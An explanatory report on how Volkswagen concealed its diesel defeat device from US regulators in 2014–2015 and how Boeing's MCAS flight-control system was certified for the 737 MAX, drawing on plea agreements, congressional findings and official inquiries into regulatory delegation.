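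## How did Volkswagen mislead regulators in 2014 and 2015?

The study that exposed Volkswagen began as an attempt to show that diesels could be clean. The European Commission's research centre had found that European diesels emitted, on average, four to seven times the NOx limit on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to test diesels sold in the United States, where limits were stricter. The ICCT hoped to persuade European lawmakers that low NOx emissions were feasible, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers who did the testing. A West Virginia University team won the contract, worth about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

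### The road tests in California

The team tested three cars in the spring of 2013. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that each car carried gas analysers, bottles of gas to calibrate them, and a meter for exhaust flow. Together with a driver and a passenger, this equipment added at least 300 kilograms to each car.

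The study called the cars A, B and C. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that two of them were Volkswagens. These two, A and B, had the same 2.0-litre engine, but A controlled NOx with a NOx trap and B with urea. C was a heavier car from another maker, with a 3.0-litre engine and a urea system. The researchers checked all three for fault codes and found none.

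They drove five routes: a highway near Los Angeles, a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 metres, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) also tested the two Volkswagens on the standard city schedule at its laboratory in El Monte. The limit for NOx was 43 milligrams per kilometre, and the table gives average emissions in the same unit.

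| Route | Vehicle A (Volkswagen, NOx trap) | Vehicle B (Volkswagen, urea) | Vehicle C (other maker, urea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles highway | 614 | 344 | 48 |
| Los Angeles city | 989 | 809 | 70 |
| Mountain road | 1,505 | 671 | 409 |
| San Diego city | 1,480 | 675 | – |
| San Francisco city | – | 815 | 53 |
| CARB laboratory, city schedule | 22 | 16 | – |

On the road, Vehicle A emitted up to 35 times the limit and Vehicle B up to 19 times. Vehicle C stayed fairly close to the limit except in the mountains, which showed that a diesel could be nearly as clean in city traffic as the ICCT had hoped.

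Thompson and colleagues suggested several reasons why B might emit so much more than C, including a catalyst that was too small and injecting less urea so that owners could refill the tank less often. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, but the second explanation was close to what Audi was doing with its 3.0-litre engine.

The team also drove Vehicle B nearly 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit. They met the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control set to about 120 kilometres per hour, so a regulator who tested the car only under those conditions would have found nothing wrong.

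### A year of false explanations

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, two months before the university submitted its final report. Engineers then formed a task force to prepare answers for regulators, according to the Statement of Facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Department of Justice. The statement also describes how Supervisors A, D and E, who were responsible for engine development and product safety, decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate.

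On 28 April, the task force briefed Supervisor E on the study. Its presentation covered the substantial fines per vehicle that Volkswagen could face if regulators discovered the defeat device. In May, an employee emailed Supervisor D about a meeting at which Supervisor A and others had discussed the risks and the company's options. Supervisor D replied that he was in "direct touch" with the head of quality management, and asked the employee to keep the matter confidential.

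CARB, working with the EPA, wanted to know why the cars polluted so much more on the road. In a presentation to CARB on 1 October 2014, Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems.

That December, Volkswagen gave notice of a voluntary recall. Prosecutors later alleged that the company knew the repair was a sham, because it left the defeat device in place. The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Updated Emissions Cheat in 2014, Hid It From EPA and CARB* reports this allegation from the indictment of James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the engine in Germany and then led diesel compliance at the American subsidiary. Liang pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also alleged in the indictment that Volkswagen gave regulators false data and test results to make the emissions look like the result of innocent mechanical faults.

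CARB also began to suspect the larger 3.0-litre diesel engine. On 27 January 2015, it told Volkswagen that it would not approve 2016 models with that engine until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely assured CARB of this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

### What would have refuted each explanation?

When a product does worse in use than in the official test, the company can blame the measurement, how people used the product, or a faulty part. It can also promise a repair, which postpones the argument about the cause.

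The plea agreement does not mention any claim of measurement error, and the university's tests would have made one hard to defend. The university ran its portable analyser alongside CARB's laboratory instruments while Vehicle B was on the rollers. The portable analyser measured 15 milligrams per kilometre and the laboratory instruments 18, so if anything the portable analyser read low. The same type of equipment also found emissions near the limit in Vehicle C.

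Volkswagen blamed driving patterns. But the Los Angeles city route followed, with small changes, the streets on which the federal test was modelled, and Vehicle A emitted 23 times the limit there. The road tests also started with warm engines, which should have helped the cars. The laboratory test includes the first minutes after a cold start, when NOx controls work poorly. The excuse was more plausible for the mountain road, where even Vehicle C emitted almost ten times the limit.

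The better way to check this excuse was to keep the car on the laboratory rollers and change the test schedule, for example by driving the same speeds in a different order. If emissions then rose sharply, harder driving could not be the reason. Driving the original schedule on a road was a more obvious check, but it could have given the wrong answer. A Volkswagen that followed the schedule closely enough might have stayed in test mode and run clean, which would have seemed to confirm that driving patterns were to blame.

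Technical faults do not easily explain the high emissions on the road. Both Volkswagens had passed in CARB's laboratory, where a broken part should also have raised emissions. They also had different systems for removing NOx, so one defective component could not easily explain both. Thompson and colleagues did find that Vehicle A's NOx emissions rose by 19% to 97% when it was burning soot out of its particulate filter, but even on drives when this did not happen, it emitted at least nine times the limit.

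These two excuses alone did not delay CARB for long, since the recall notice came only about two months after the October presentation. The promised repair delayed CARB longer. A regulator can show that a repair doesn't work by measuring repaired cars on the road, but only after the maker releases the new software and owners bring in their cars. Volkswagen was still offering fixes in the first half of 2015 and did not admit the truth until about eight months after the recall notice.

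Audi gave a simpler assurance by denying that there was a problem. A road test of one 3.0-litre car could have cast doubt on that denial, but regulators did not publicly accuse the company over that engine until November 2015, more than seven months after CARB approved the 2016 models.

### The summer of 2015

CARB asked increasingly specific questions about the 2.0-litre cars and did more of its own testing. Regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. Supervisors in Germany asked for a briefing, which Supervisors A and D attended on 27 July.

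Volkswagen continued to hide the defeat device. On 5 August, two employees met a CARB official in Traverse City, Michigan, to discuss the emissions again, and did not mention the device. On 18 August, Supervisors A and D and others approved a script for employees to follow at a meeting with CARB the next day. The script was meant to keep the device hidden so that CARB would approve the 2016 cars.

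At that meeting, in El Monte, one employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some of the 2.0-litre cars treated their exhaust differently on the test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen had never told American regulators this before.

Supervisor D formally admitted the defeat device to CARB and the EPA on 3 September, but falsely implied that he had only just learned of it. The agencies made the case public on 18 September. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* put the number of cars at roughly 482,000. At a launch event that month, Michael Horn, who ran the American subsidiary, said that the company had been dishonest with both agencies and that "we have totally screwed up", according to a lawsuit by the Maryland Attorney General.

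### Why did the concealment end?

The employee's disclosure determined when the deception came out, but it would probably have come out anyway. By August, Volkswagen had used up its more plausible explanations, and it could not sell the 2016 cars without certificates. The company could have invented another excuse, but CARB would have had little reason to accept it without testing it.

The threat to withhold certificates was powerful, as the truck-engine makers had found in 1998, but it had failed against Audi. In January 2015, CARB refused to approve the 3.0-litre cars until it had an answer, and two months later it accepted a false one. The main difference was that CARB could check Volkswagen's statements about the 2.0-litre engine against the university's road measurements and its own further tests, while for the 3.0-litre engine it relied on what Audi told it.

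More specific questions also helped, because an answer such as "driving patterns" is hard to disprove unless someone asks which patterns and how much they raise emissions. But questions alone would not have been enough, because Volkswagen's employees gave false answers for more than a year.

### The second denial

After the admission, CARB wrote to carmakers announcing enhanced tests for modern diesel cars. On 2 November 2015, the EPA issued a second notice of violation, which covered some models from 2014 to 2016 with the larger 3.0-litre engine. CARB sent Volkswagen its own letter the same day, which *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations* attributes to recent testing.

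Volkswagen responded that day by publicly denying that it had installed software in these engines "to alter emissions characteristics in a forbidden manner". It had confessed to cheating with the smaller engine two months earlier.

This denial lasted 17 days. On 19 November, Audi representatives told the EPA that the 3.0-litre cars had at least three undisclosed auxiliary emission control devices (AECDs). When the EPA questioned them, they conceded that one was a defeat device. They also acknowledged that the problem affected every model year since 2009, not just the recent ones the agencies had listed. Audi did not reveal further elements of the other two devices, which affected how much urea the cars injected, until May 2016. In July, it conceded that parts of both met the definition of a defeat device.

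Audi admitted to the cheating in stages, and its first admission came only after regulators had test results. The regulators could not rely on its earlier denial or treat its first confession as a full account.

### The destruction of documents

While Volkswagen prepared its September admission, some employees were deleting evidence. Lawyers at the American subsidiary drafted a litigation hold, an order to preserve documents that might matter in a legal case. On 26 August, they sent it to an in-house lawyer in Germany, whom the plea agreement calls Attorney A.

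The next day, Attorney A met engineers to discuss the defeat device. He told them that a hold was imminent and that they should check their documents. Several of them understood this as advice to delete files before the hold began. He repeated the recommendation on 31 August, at a meeting to prepare the admission. The hold took effect in Germany on 1 September. Around that date, at least two employees also asked colleagues at the Berlin engineering firm that had helped develop the software to delete documents.

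On 3 September, the day Supervisor D confessed in California, Supervisor A asked Supervisor D's assistant to search Supervisor D's office for a hard drive that contained managers' emails. Supervisor A later told his own assistant to throw it away. On 15 September, an employee asked Attorney A what to do with new documents that could harm the company. The attorney advised keeping new data on USB drives and saving only final versions on Volkswagen's system, and only if necessary.

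About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents. Volkswagen later recovered many of them, reported the deletions to prosecutors and pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice.

### What did senior executives know?

Volkswagen has admitted that Supervisors A, D and E knew about the defeat device and chose to hide it from regulators in 2014. Supervisor A was in charge of about 10,000 people. The company made this admission on its own behalf. The plea agreement bars Volkswagen from contradicting the Statement of Facts, but individual officers and employees can still dispute it in cases against them.

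The statement does not attribute knowledge to anyone on the management board or give a full list of those at the July briefing. Supervisor D's email shows that he was in contact with the head of quality management, but does not show what he told him.

The main dispute is over what Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until September 2015, knew and approved. A US indictment made public in 2018 alleges that he was told of the cheating in May 2014 and again in July 2015, and that he agreed to continue deceiving regulators. Winterkorn denied wrongdoing.

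## How was the 737 MAX certified with a dangerous flight-control system?

Unlike Volkswagen, which kept its software secret from regulators, Boeing told the FAA about the software that later brought down two 737 MAX airliners, and identified it by name. But Boeing left out important facts, did not update some documents when the design changed, and told different FAA offices different things.

What a company tells a regulator can be wrong in four ways:

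- A false statement is one that the company knows to be untrue.
- An omission leaves out something relevant that the company knows.
- An outdated document was accurate once, but the product has changed since.
- A mistaken assumption is something the company sincerely believes that turns out to be wrong.

Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX involved all four, at different stages and by different people.

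### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011, Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that the old engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing had to mount the new ones further forward and higher up.

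This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the 737 MAX, adding engine thrust at a high angle of attack pitched the nose up further. Test pilots also found that the control column's resistance slackened as they pulled back in a wind-up turn, a tight, high-speed corkscrew that they fly for certification. FAA rules require a smooth feel. Airline pilots would not normally fly this manoeuvre, but the FAA could have refused to approve an aircraft that handled badly in it.

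Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem. It then chose software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could raise the nose, but while the false reading continued, MCAS could keep pushing it back down. To stop MCAS permanently, they had to cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches.

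The day before the first crash, this happened to a Lion Air crew in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to use the switches, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. On 29 October 2018, a different crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

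Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power over it. Pilots could also override it by pulling back on the stick.

### Why did Boeing present MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim?

Older 737s had a function called Speed Trim which, like MCAS, moves the stabiliser automatically. In May 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. They complained in the company's compliance database that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because manuals and training would have to change. According to the minutes, sent out in June, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The group planned to keep using the name MCAS internally but describe the function to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim.

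The group asked an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who made compliance findings on the FAA's behalf, whether this was acceptable, and the representative agreed that it was.

The FAA decides how much training pilots need before they can switch to a new version of an aircraft. Boeing wanted it to require no more than Level B training, which a pilot could complete in hours on a computer or tablet. For Level D, pilots had to travel to a full-flight simulator, a machine costing millions of dollars, and could not fly paying passengers in the meantime. An aircraft that needed only Level B was therefore more attractive to airlines that already flew 737s.

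The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Boeing, under which prosecutors agreed to drop a charge if the company met certain conditions, estimates that Boeing saved $243.6 million by avoiding simulator training. Boeing had also offered Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed retraining. Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, said at the hearing published as *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) that this contract could have cost Boeing $300 million. That exceeds the estimated saving, so the estimate may not include such rebates.

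Boeing told the House committee in 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS. It said its employees had repeatedly described the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines, and had called it "new". Boeing did, for example, show Southwest two slides in 2014 explaining what MCAS did. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed the system and that calling it part of Speed Trim was technically accurate. It objected that Boeing had chosen that description to avoid scrutiny, and the minutes support the objection.

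So the description played down what was new about MCAS without stating anything false, which made it closer to an omission. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020) reports that Boeing mentioned MCAS at meetings with the FAA in 2012 and 2013 but focused on the engines and other major changes.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities, later concluded that with fuller information the FAA would probably have written an issue paper, a document it uses to work through unusual design questions. Writing it would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the control column. None of the 88 issue papers the FAA wrote on the 737 MAX was specifically about MCAS.

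### The hazard rating and the four-second assumption

Aircraft makers rate each possible failure by how bad its effects would be. The FAA calls a failure catastrophic if it would probably kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should never have catastrophic results. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS one level below catastrophic, as hazardous. If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, the company would have had trouble justifying relying on a single sensor.

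That rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed that an unintended activation would feel like a runaway stabiliser, an emergency that pilots train for, and that they would respond within four seconds.

In 2012, two Boeing test pilots tried this in a simulator. One, working with a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic" because the aircraft had picked up too much speed to recover. An engineer then asked colleagues whether to raise the rating, since some pilots might not recognise the problem quickly enough.

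Boeing kept the lower rating. Between 2015 and 2018, it recorded the slow reaction in six versions of an internal document on MCAS, the last of them after the aircraft had begun carrying passengers. Boeing told the House committee that it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA.

The four-second figure was a mistaken assumption, but Boeing did not invent it. FAA guidance used the same figure for a runaway stabiliser, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance. One slow test pilot in a simulator could not prove the assumption wrong, but test pilots are highly skilled, and an airline pilot taken by surprise might well be slower. Boeing also failed to pass on the simulator result, though this may not have broken a rule, since the committee found no specific requirement to share it.

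The simulator tests were also easier than a real sensor failure. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor can set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and can cause the displays to show the wrong airspeed and altitude. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all of this at once. None of the crews on the two fatal flights and the earlier Lion Air flight reacted as Boeing had assumed.

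### The 2016 redesign

MCAS was originally designed to activate only at high speed, between about 0.6 and 0.8 times the speed of sound, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly when close to a stall at lower speeds, and Boeing decided to use MCAS to correct this too. The new version could activate at as little as 0.2 times the speed of sound, which includes speeds used around take-off and landing. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far.

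Keith Leverkuhn, who managed the 737 MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief engineer, approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. Teal later told committee staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react.

Teal also said that Boeing would have to update its certification plans after such a change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated those plans, or some of the safety documents, to cover low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent documents to the FAA detailing the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

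The FAA had a chance to notice because it had kept the review of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, one for the stabiliser and one for the automatic flight controls. Boeing submitted the stabiliser analysis in November 2016, eight months after the redesign. The FAA accepted it the next month and let Boeing's own unit approve it. In January 2017, the agency sent back the other analysis for corrections and let the same unit give it final approval.

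Even a careful reader of the certification documents might have missed the danger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the documents would not have shown FAA staff which sensor signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. A draft FAA review after the first crash similarly found that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from the safety assessment.

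Some FAA staff did know about the redesign, but it depended on their job:

| FAA staff | Their task | What they knew about the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-test staff | Test the aircraft in the air | They knew about it, and Boeing says FAA staff saw the new version working |
| Certification engineers | Review the design and safety documents | Key engineers told the inspector general that they did not know |
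| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Decide how much training pilots need | They did not know until after the first crash |

Boeing says it told the FAA about the expansion of MCAS on "numerous occasions". The Department of Justice partly supports this, finding that Boeing had told FAA staff responsible for the aircraft's safety standards. But Courthouse News quotes the inspector general's finding that certification engineers said they were "unaware of the revision to MCAS". Both accounts can be true if Boeing told the people who flew the aircraft but left the change out of the documents that engineers read.

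The best-supported finding about this stage is therefore that documents were outdated. The evidence that Boeing was trying to hide the redesign from the engineers is weaker, because Boeing let other FAA staff watch the new version fly.

In its draft review, the FAA identified no violations of its rules by Boeing. According to the trade publication AJOT, the House committee's senior Republicans said in 2020 that the FAA had followed its process and that the decisions rested on assumptions that now needed re-evaluation. In the committee's report, its Democratic staff argued that the rules were inadequate if an aircraft this dangerous complied with them.

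### Mark Forkner and the pilot-training decision

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, led the team that gave the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group the information it needed to decide on training. In a December 2014 email, he wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders".

In June 2015, Forkner and other Boeing employees told the group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was true at the time.

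On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual and training material. He wrote that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", meaning far outside the conditions of ordinary flight. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign.

The House committee found no evidence that Forkner knew about the redesign either, although the timing looks suspicious. Leverkuhn and Teal said someone should have told him but were not certain anyone had. On this evidence, his email was wrong because his information was outdated.

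Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, testified that the company wanted to give pilots the information they needed to fly the aircraft without overloading them with technical details. The committee replied that the 2013 minutes recorded a different reason, the cost of extra training and certification. Boeing could have had both reasons, but leaving MCAS out of the manual made the company's assumption about pilots' reactions riskier, because pilots had to respond within seconds to a system that most of them had never heard of.

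In August 2016, the FAA provisionally chose Level B. On 15 November, Forkner was flying a simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He told a colleague in an internal chat that it was "running rampant in the sim on me", and added, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it was not a lie, because no one had told the two of them. Around that time, a senior engineer confirmed to Forkner that MCAS could now operate outside wind-up turns.

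Forkner had apparently been repeating outdated information until then, but now he knew about the change. According to the facts Boeing accepted in its agreement with the Department of Justice, an FAA employee asked him about the simulator session shortly afterwards, and he did not mention the change. A week after the session, he proposed deleting MCAS from the FAA's draft report on pilot training because it was "outside normal operating envelope". He repeated the request in January 2017. The FAA deleted all mention of MCAS and in July published the report, which required only Level B training.

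Boeing admitted in the agreement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA through "misleading statements, half-truths, and omissions". The agreement does not name them, but the House committee identifies Forkner as the author of the January 2017 request. Boeing's admission does not bind Forkner, whom a jury acquitted of fraud in 2022. If Boeing's account is right, his silence about the simulator session was an omission, and his later claim that MCAS worked only outside normal flight was false, since he had seen it activate at low speed.

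A clearer false statement came after the Lion Air crash. The colleague from the chat, who by then had Forkner's old job, told an FAA employee that he had not previously known about the expansion of MCAS. The chat shows he had known for about two years.

Prosecutors concluded that the deception was not widespread at Boeing and that senior management did not facilitate it. The House committee described a longer effort to play down MCAS, beginning in 2013. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because prosecutors were describing a crime that began in November 2016, while the committee included earlier decisions that may have been legal.

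### What Boeing's authorised representatives knew

Engineers serving as authorised representatives asked some of the best questions about MCAS. In December 2015, one of them asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures".

In June 2016, after the redesign, a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments to the stabiliser during a low-speed manoeuvre. The same representative recommended that Boeing investigate. When an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, another replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which both crashes showed was wrong. A third engineer realised that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, but did not think this was a safety issue.

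Boeing employees met on 22 June and agreed on a small change to fix the test pilot's problem, but decided that a faulty sensor did not justify a redesign. They reasoned that the sensor would set off other warnings and that the effect of MCAS would be small in comparison. Boeing later told the FAA that it had considered repeated activations no worse than a single one. It acknowledged that the formal certification records did not include the reasons for this judgement.

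Boeing told the House committee that a group of technical experts and pilots had considered the risk and concluded that crews could handle it with familiar techniques. The emails suggest that they sincerely believed this, but they were mistaken. When investigators of the Lion Air crash later tested the assumption in a simulator, the control column became too heavy to move after only two activations that the pilot did not counter.

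The representatives did not tell the FAA about their doubts. At least four of them also wrote, reviewed, approved or received the internal documents recording the ten-second reaction, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency about it. No specific rule required them to pass this information on. The FAA approved the system without hearing that someone acting on the agency's behalf had questioned the system's reliance on one sensor.

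## Was delegating certification to Boeing's employees to blame?

Some of the Boeing employees who made compliance findings for the FAA had doubts about MCAS but did not report them to the agency. Critics of delegation argue that federal engineers would have been more likely to pursue those doubts. Defenders reply that the FAA could not certify a modern airliner without the manufacturer's experts.

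### What the official inquiries concluded

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team, reported first, in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Five experts appointed by Elaine Chao, then Transportation Secretary, formed the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process and wrote the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its findings in September 2020. The Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General issued a timeline of the certification in 2020, without recommendations, and then an audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, in February 2021.

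| Inquiry | Task | Method | Verdict on delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review | Review the approval of the flight controls | A former chairman of the NTSB and 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities held briefings and spent two weeks on Boeing's certification documents | Extensive delegation can be safe, but the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently |
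| Special Committee | Review the certification process and suggest improvements, without investigating the crashes or evaluating the aircraft | Five experts met the FAA, Boeing, unions and trade associations over six months | Delegation is "appropriate and effective" |
| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure | Investigate the aircraft's design, development and certification | Democratic staff spent 18 months on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews | Delegation created conflicts of interest, and FAA oversight was "grossly insufficient" |
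| DOT Office of Inspector General | Assess the FAA's certification process and its oversight of Boeing's unit | Federal auditors examined both | The unit's structure did not ensure independence, and oversight was weak |

The Special Committee and the inspector general both found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but they disagreed about how well it worked. The inspector general found that weaknesses in the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

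The Special Committee's verdict is weak evidence about MCAS itself, because Chao had asked its members to collect information, not to find fault or test Boeing's assumptions. They rejected the term "self-certification", citing the rules that protect unit members' independence, but the existence of those rules does not show that Boeing followed them.

The committee's more general argument is stronger. The FAA's certification service had about 1,340 staff and relied on roughly 7,500 private designees, many of whom worked with new technology every day. Congress had also pushed the agency to delegate more, and in October 2018, the month of the Lion Air crash, a new law required the FAA to make progress towards "full utilization" of delegation.

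### How many people did the FAA have?

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, six of them senior. That left two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new to certification. World of Aviation reported that the inspector general later counted 47 employees in the office.

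The Special Committee gives a slightly lower count of 1,399 members for Boeing's unit, with 1,004 working on engineering and 395 on manufacturing. On these numbers, the unit had about 42 engineering members for every FAA engineer in the office.

The ratio alone does not show that oversight was inadequate, because checking a finding takes less work than making it. But the 24 engineers had to both audit Boeing's unit and make the findings the FAA had kept for itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review doubted there were enough of them and noted that some had little experience with key technical features of the 737 MAX.

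Boeing divided the project into 93 certification plans, each setting out how it would show that a part of the aircraft met the rules. The FAA initially kept 58 of them, along with 67 of the 129 flight-test plans, but delegated more as the project went on, including safety documents on MCAS. The Special Committee considered this normal for a large project, and stressed that the FAA had delegated approval of the flight controls only after several years of review. The international team was more critical, observing that the FAA did not seem to let many other companies' units accept certification plans.

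### Would federal engineers have caught MCAS?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS "would likely have resulted in design changes" that made it safer. But the team found that Boeing's certification documents left key details of MCAS unclear, so federal engineers who relied on them could have missed the danger too.

The FAA would also have read Boeing's hazard analysis too late to influence the design of MCAS, because Boeing submitted it only when the aircraft was about to begin official flight tests. The agency received a summary, while important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

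The safety assessment was also out of date. It covered Revision C of the software requirements, in which MCAS worked only at high speed. Boeing extended it to low speeds in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The international team found no documented safety analysis of either later version, so even someone who read the assessment carefully would have been checking a version that Boeing had already replaced.

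Boeing also had an analysis of how one fault could spread through the aircraft's systems. European regulators had recommended that Boeing submit it as part of certification, but Boeing kept it internal. The analysis might not have exposed the danger either. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it covered only what Boeing considered the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. A reviewer would still have had to ask what one false reading could do on its own.

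According to the Special Committee, FAA inspectors shared Boeing's assumption that pilots would treat an MCAS malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, so federal engineers might not have questioned it. The FAA also had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines.

Boeing also influenced federal staff. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour, including a dispute over protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cable from engine debris. After the crashes, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" these tests too.

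Federal engineers would therefore probably have missed the danger if given the same documents at the same stage. They would have had a much better chance of catching it if they had worked with the designers from the beginning. They could then have heard the unit member's 2015 question about relying on one sensor, and perhaps learned of the test pilot's slow reaction in the simulator.

Boeing's procedures made it difficult for members of its certification unit to talk directly with FAA engineers. A member with a concern first had to try to resolve it within the unit. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact only to clarify a method of compliance that the FAA had already documented, and the member then had to submit a summary of the conversation. Even the Special Committee, which defended delegation, asked the FAA to clarify when unit members could talk directly with its specialists.

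The strongest criticism of delegation at Boeing is therefore that it separated the people who knew about the problem from those with the authority to refuse approval. Replacing company engineers with federal ones would have helped only if they had also learned what the company knew.

### Did Boeing put pressure on its unit members?

Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016, while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Of those who answered, 39% said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

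The FAA's oversight office also interviewed members of Boeing's engineering unit, made a formal finding about undue pressure and required Boeing to correct the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that conflicting priorities might be a cause of the pressure. After the crashes, a Senate Commerce Committee report based on whistleblowers' accounts said that the FAA was still investigating undue pressure in the unit, and that Boeing had not listened to engineers with relevant expertise during the 737 MAX and 787 programmes.

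The survey is good evidence that many unit members felt pressure, but not that pressure caused the approval of MCAS. It recorded perceptions, so it cannot show how often anyone changed a finding. The surviving emails about MCAS suggest honest misjudgement rather than orders to keep quiet, but someone who drops a concern out of fear for their career may leave no email about it.

### What did Congress change in 2020?

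In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a spending law. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* links the reforms to concerns about delegation, changes to older designs, automated flight controls and assumptions about how pilots react.

Manufacturers of large airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. They must explain what it does and how it can fail, and report later changes to it. These rules would clearly have covered MCAS and its 2016 redesign. The FAA must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the findings that depend on them.

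The act made three main changes for unit members. The FAA must now approve each new member at these manufacturers, whereas previously it oversaw appointments but did not help select members. It must also assign its own specialists to advise unit members, which gives members a direct contact at the agency. Supervisors who harass or threaten unit members, or give them conflicting duties, can face civil penalties.

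The disclosure rule addresses the weakness that mattered most for MCAS. But Volkswagen disobeyed a similar rule, which required carmakers to list every auxiliary emission control device (AECD). The disclosure rule is likely to work better when a company overlooks the importance of a change than when it is determined to hide it.

### Has oversight of Boeing's designs improved?

The act also required an expert panel to review the safety culture and delegated units of companies that make large aircraft. The panel reported in February 2024, after studying more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewing more than 250 people. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against unit members, particularly through their pay and furlough ranking. The panel also found a "disconnect" between Boeing's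 senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture.

These findings suggest that the reforms had helped but had not made unit members independent. Although Congress had made interference illegal, Boeing still employed the people who were supposed to judge its work.

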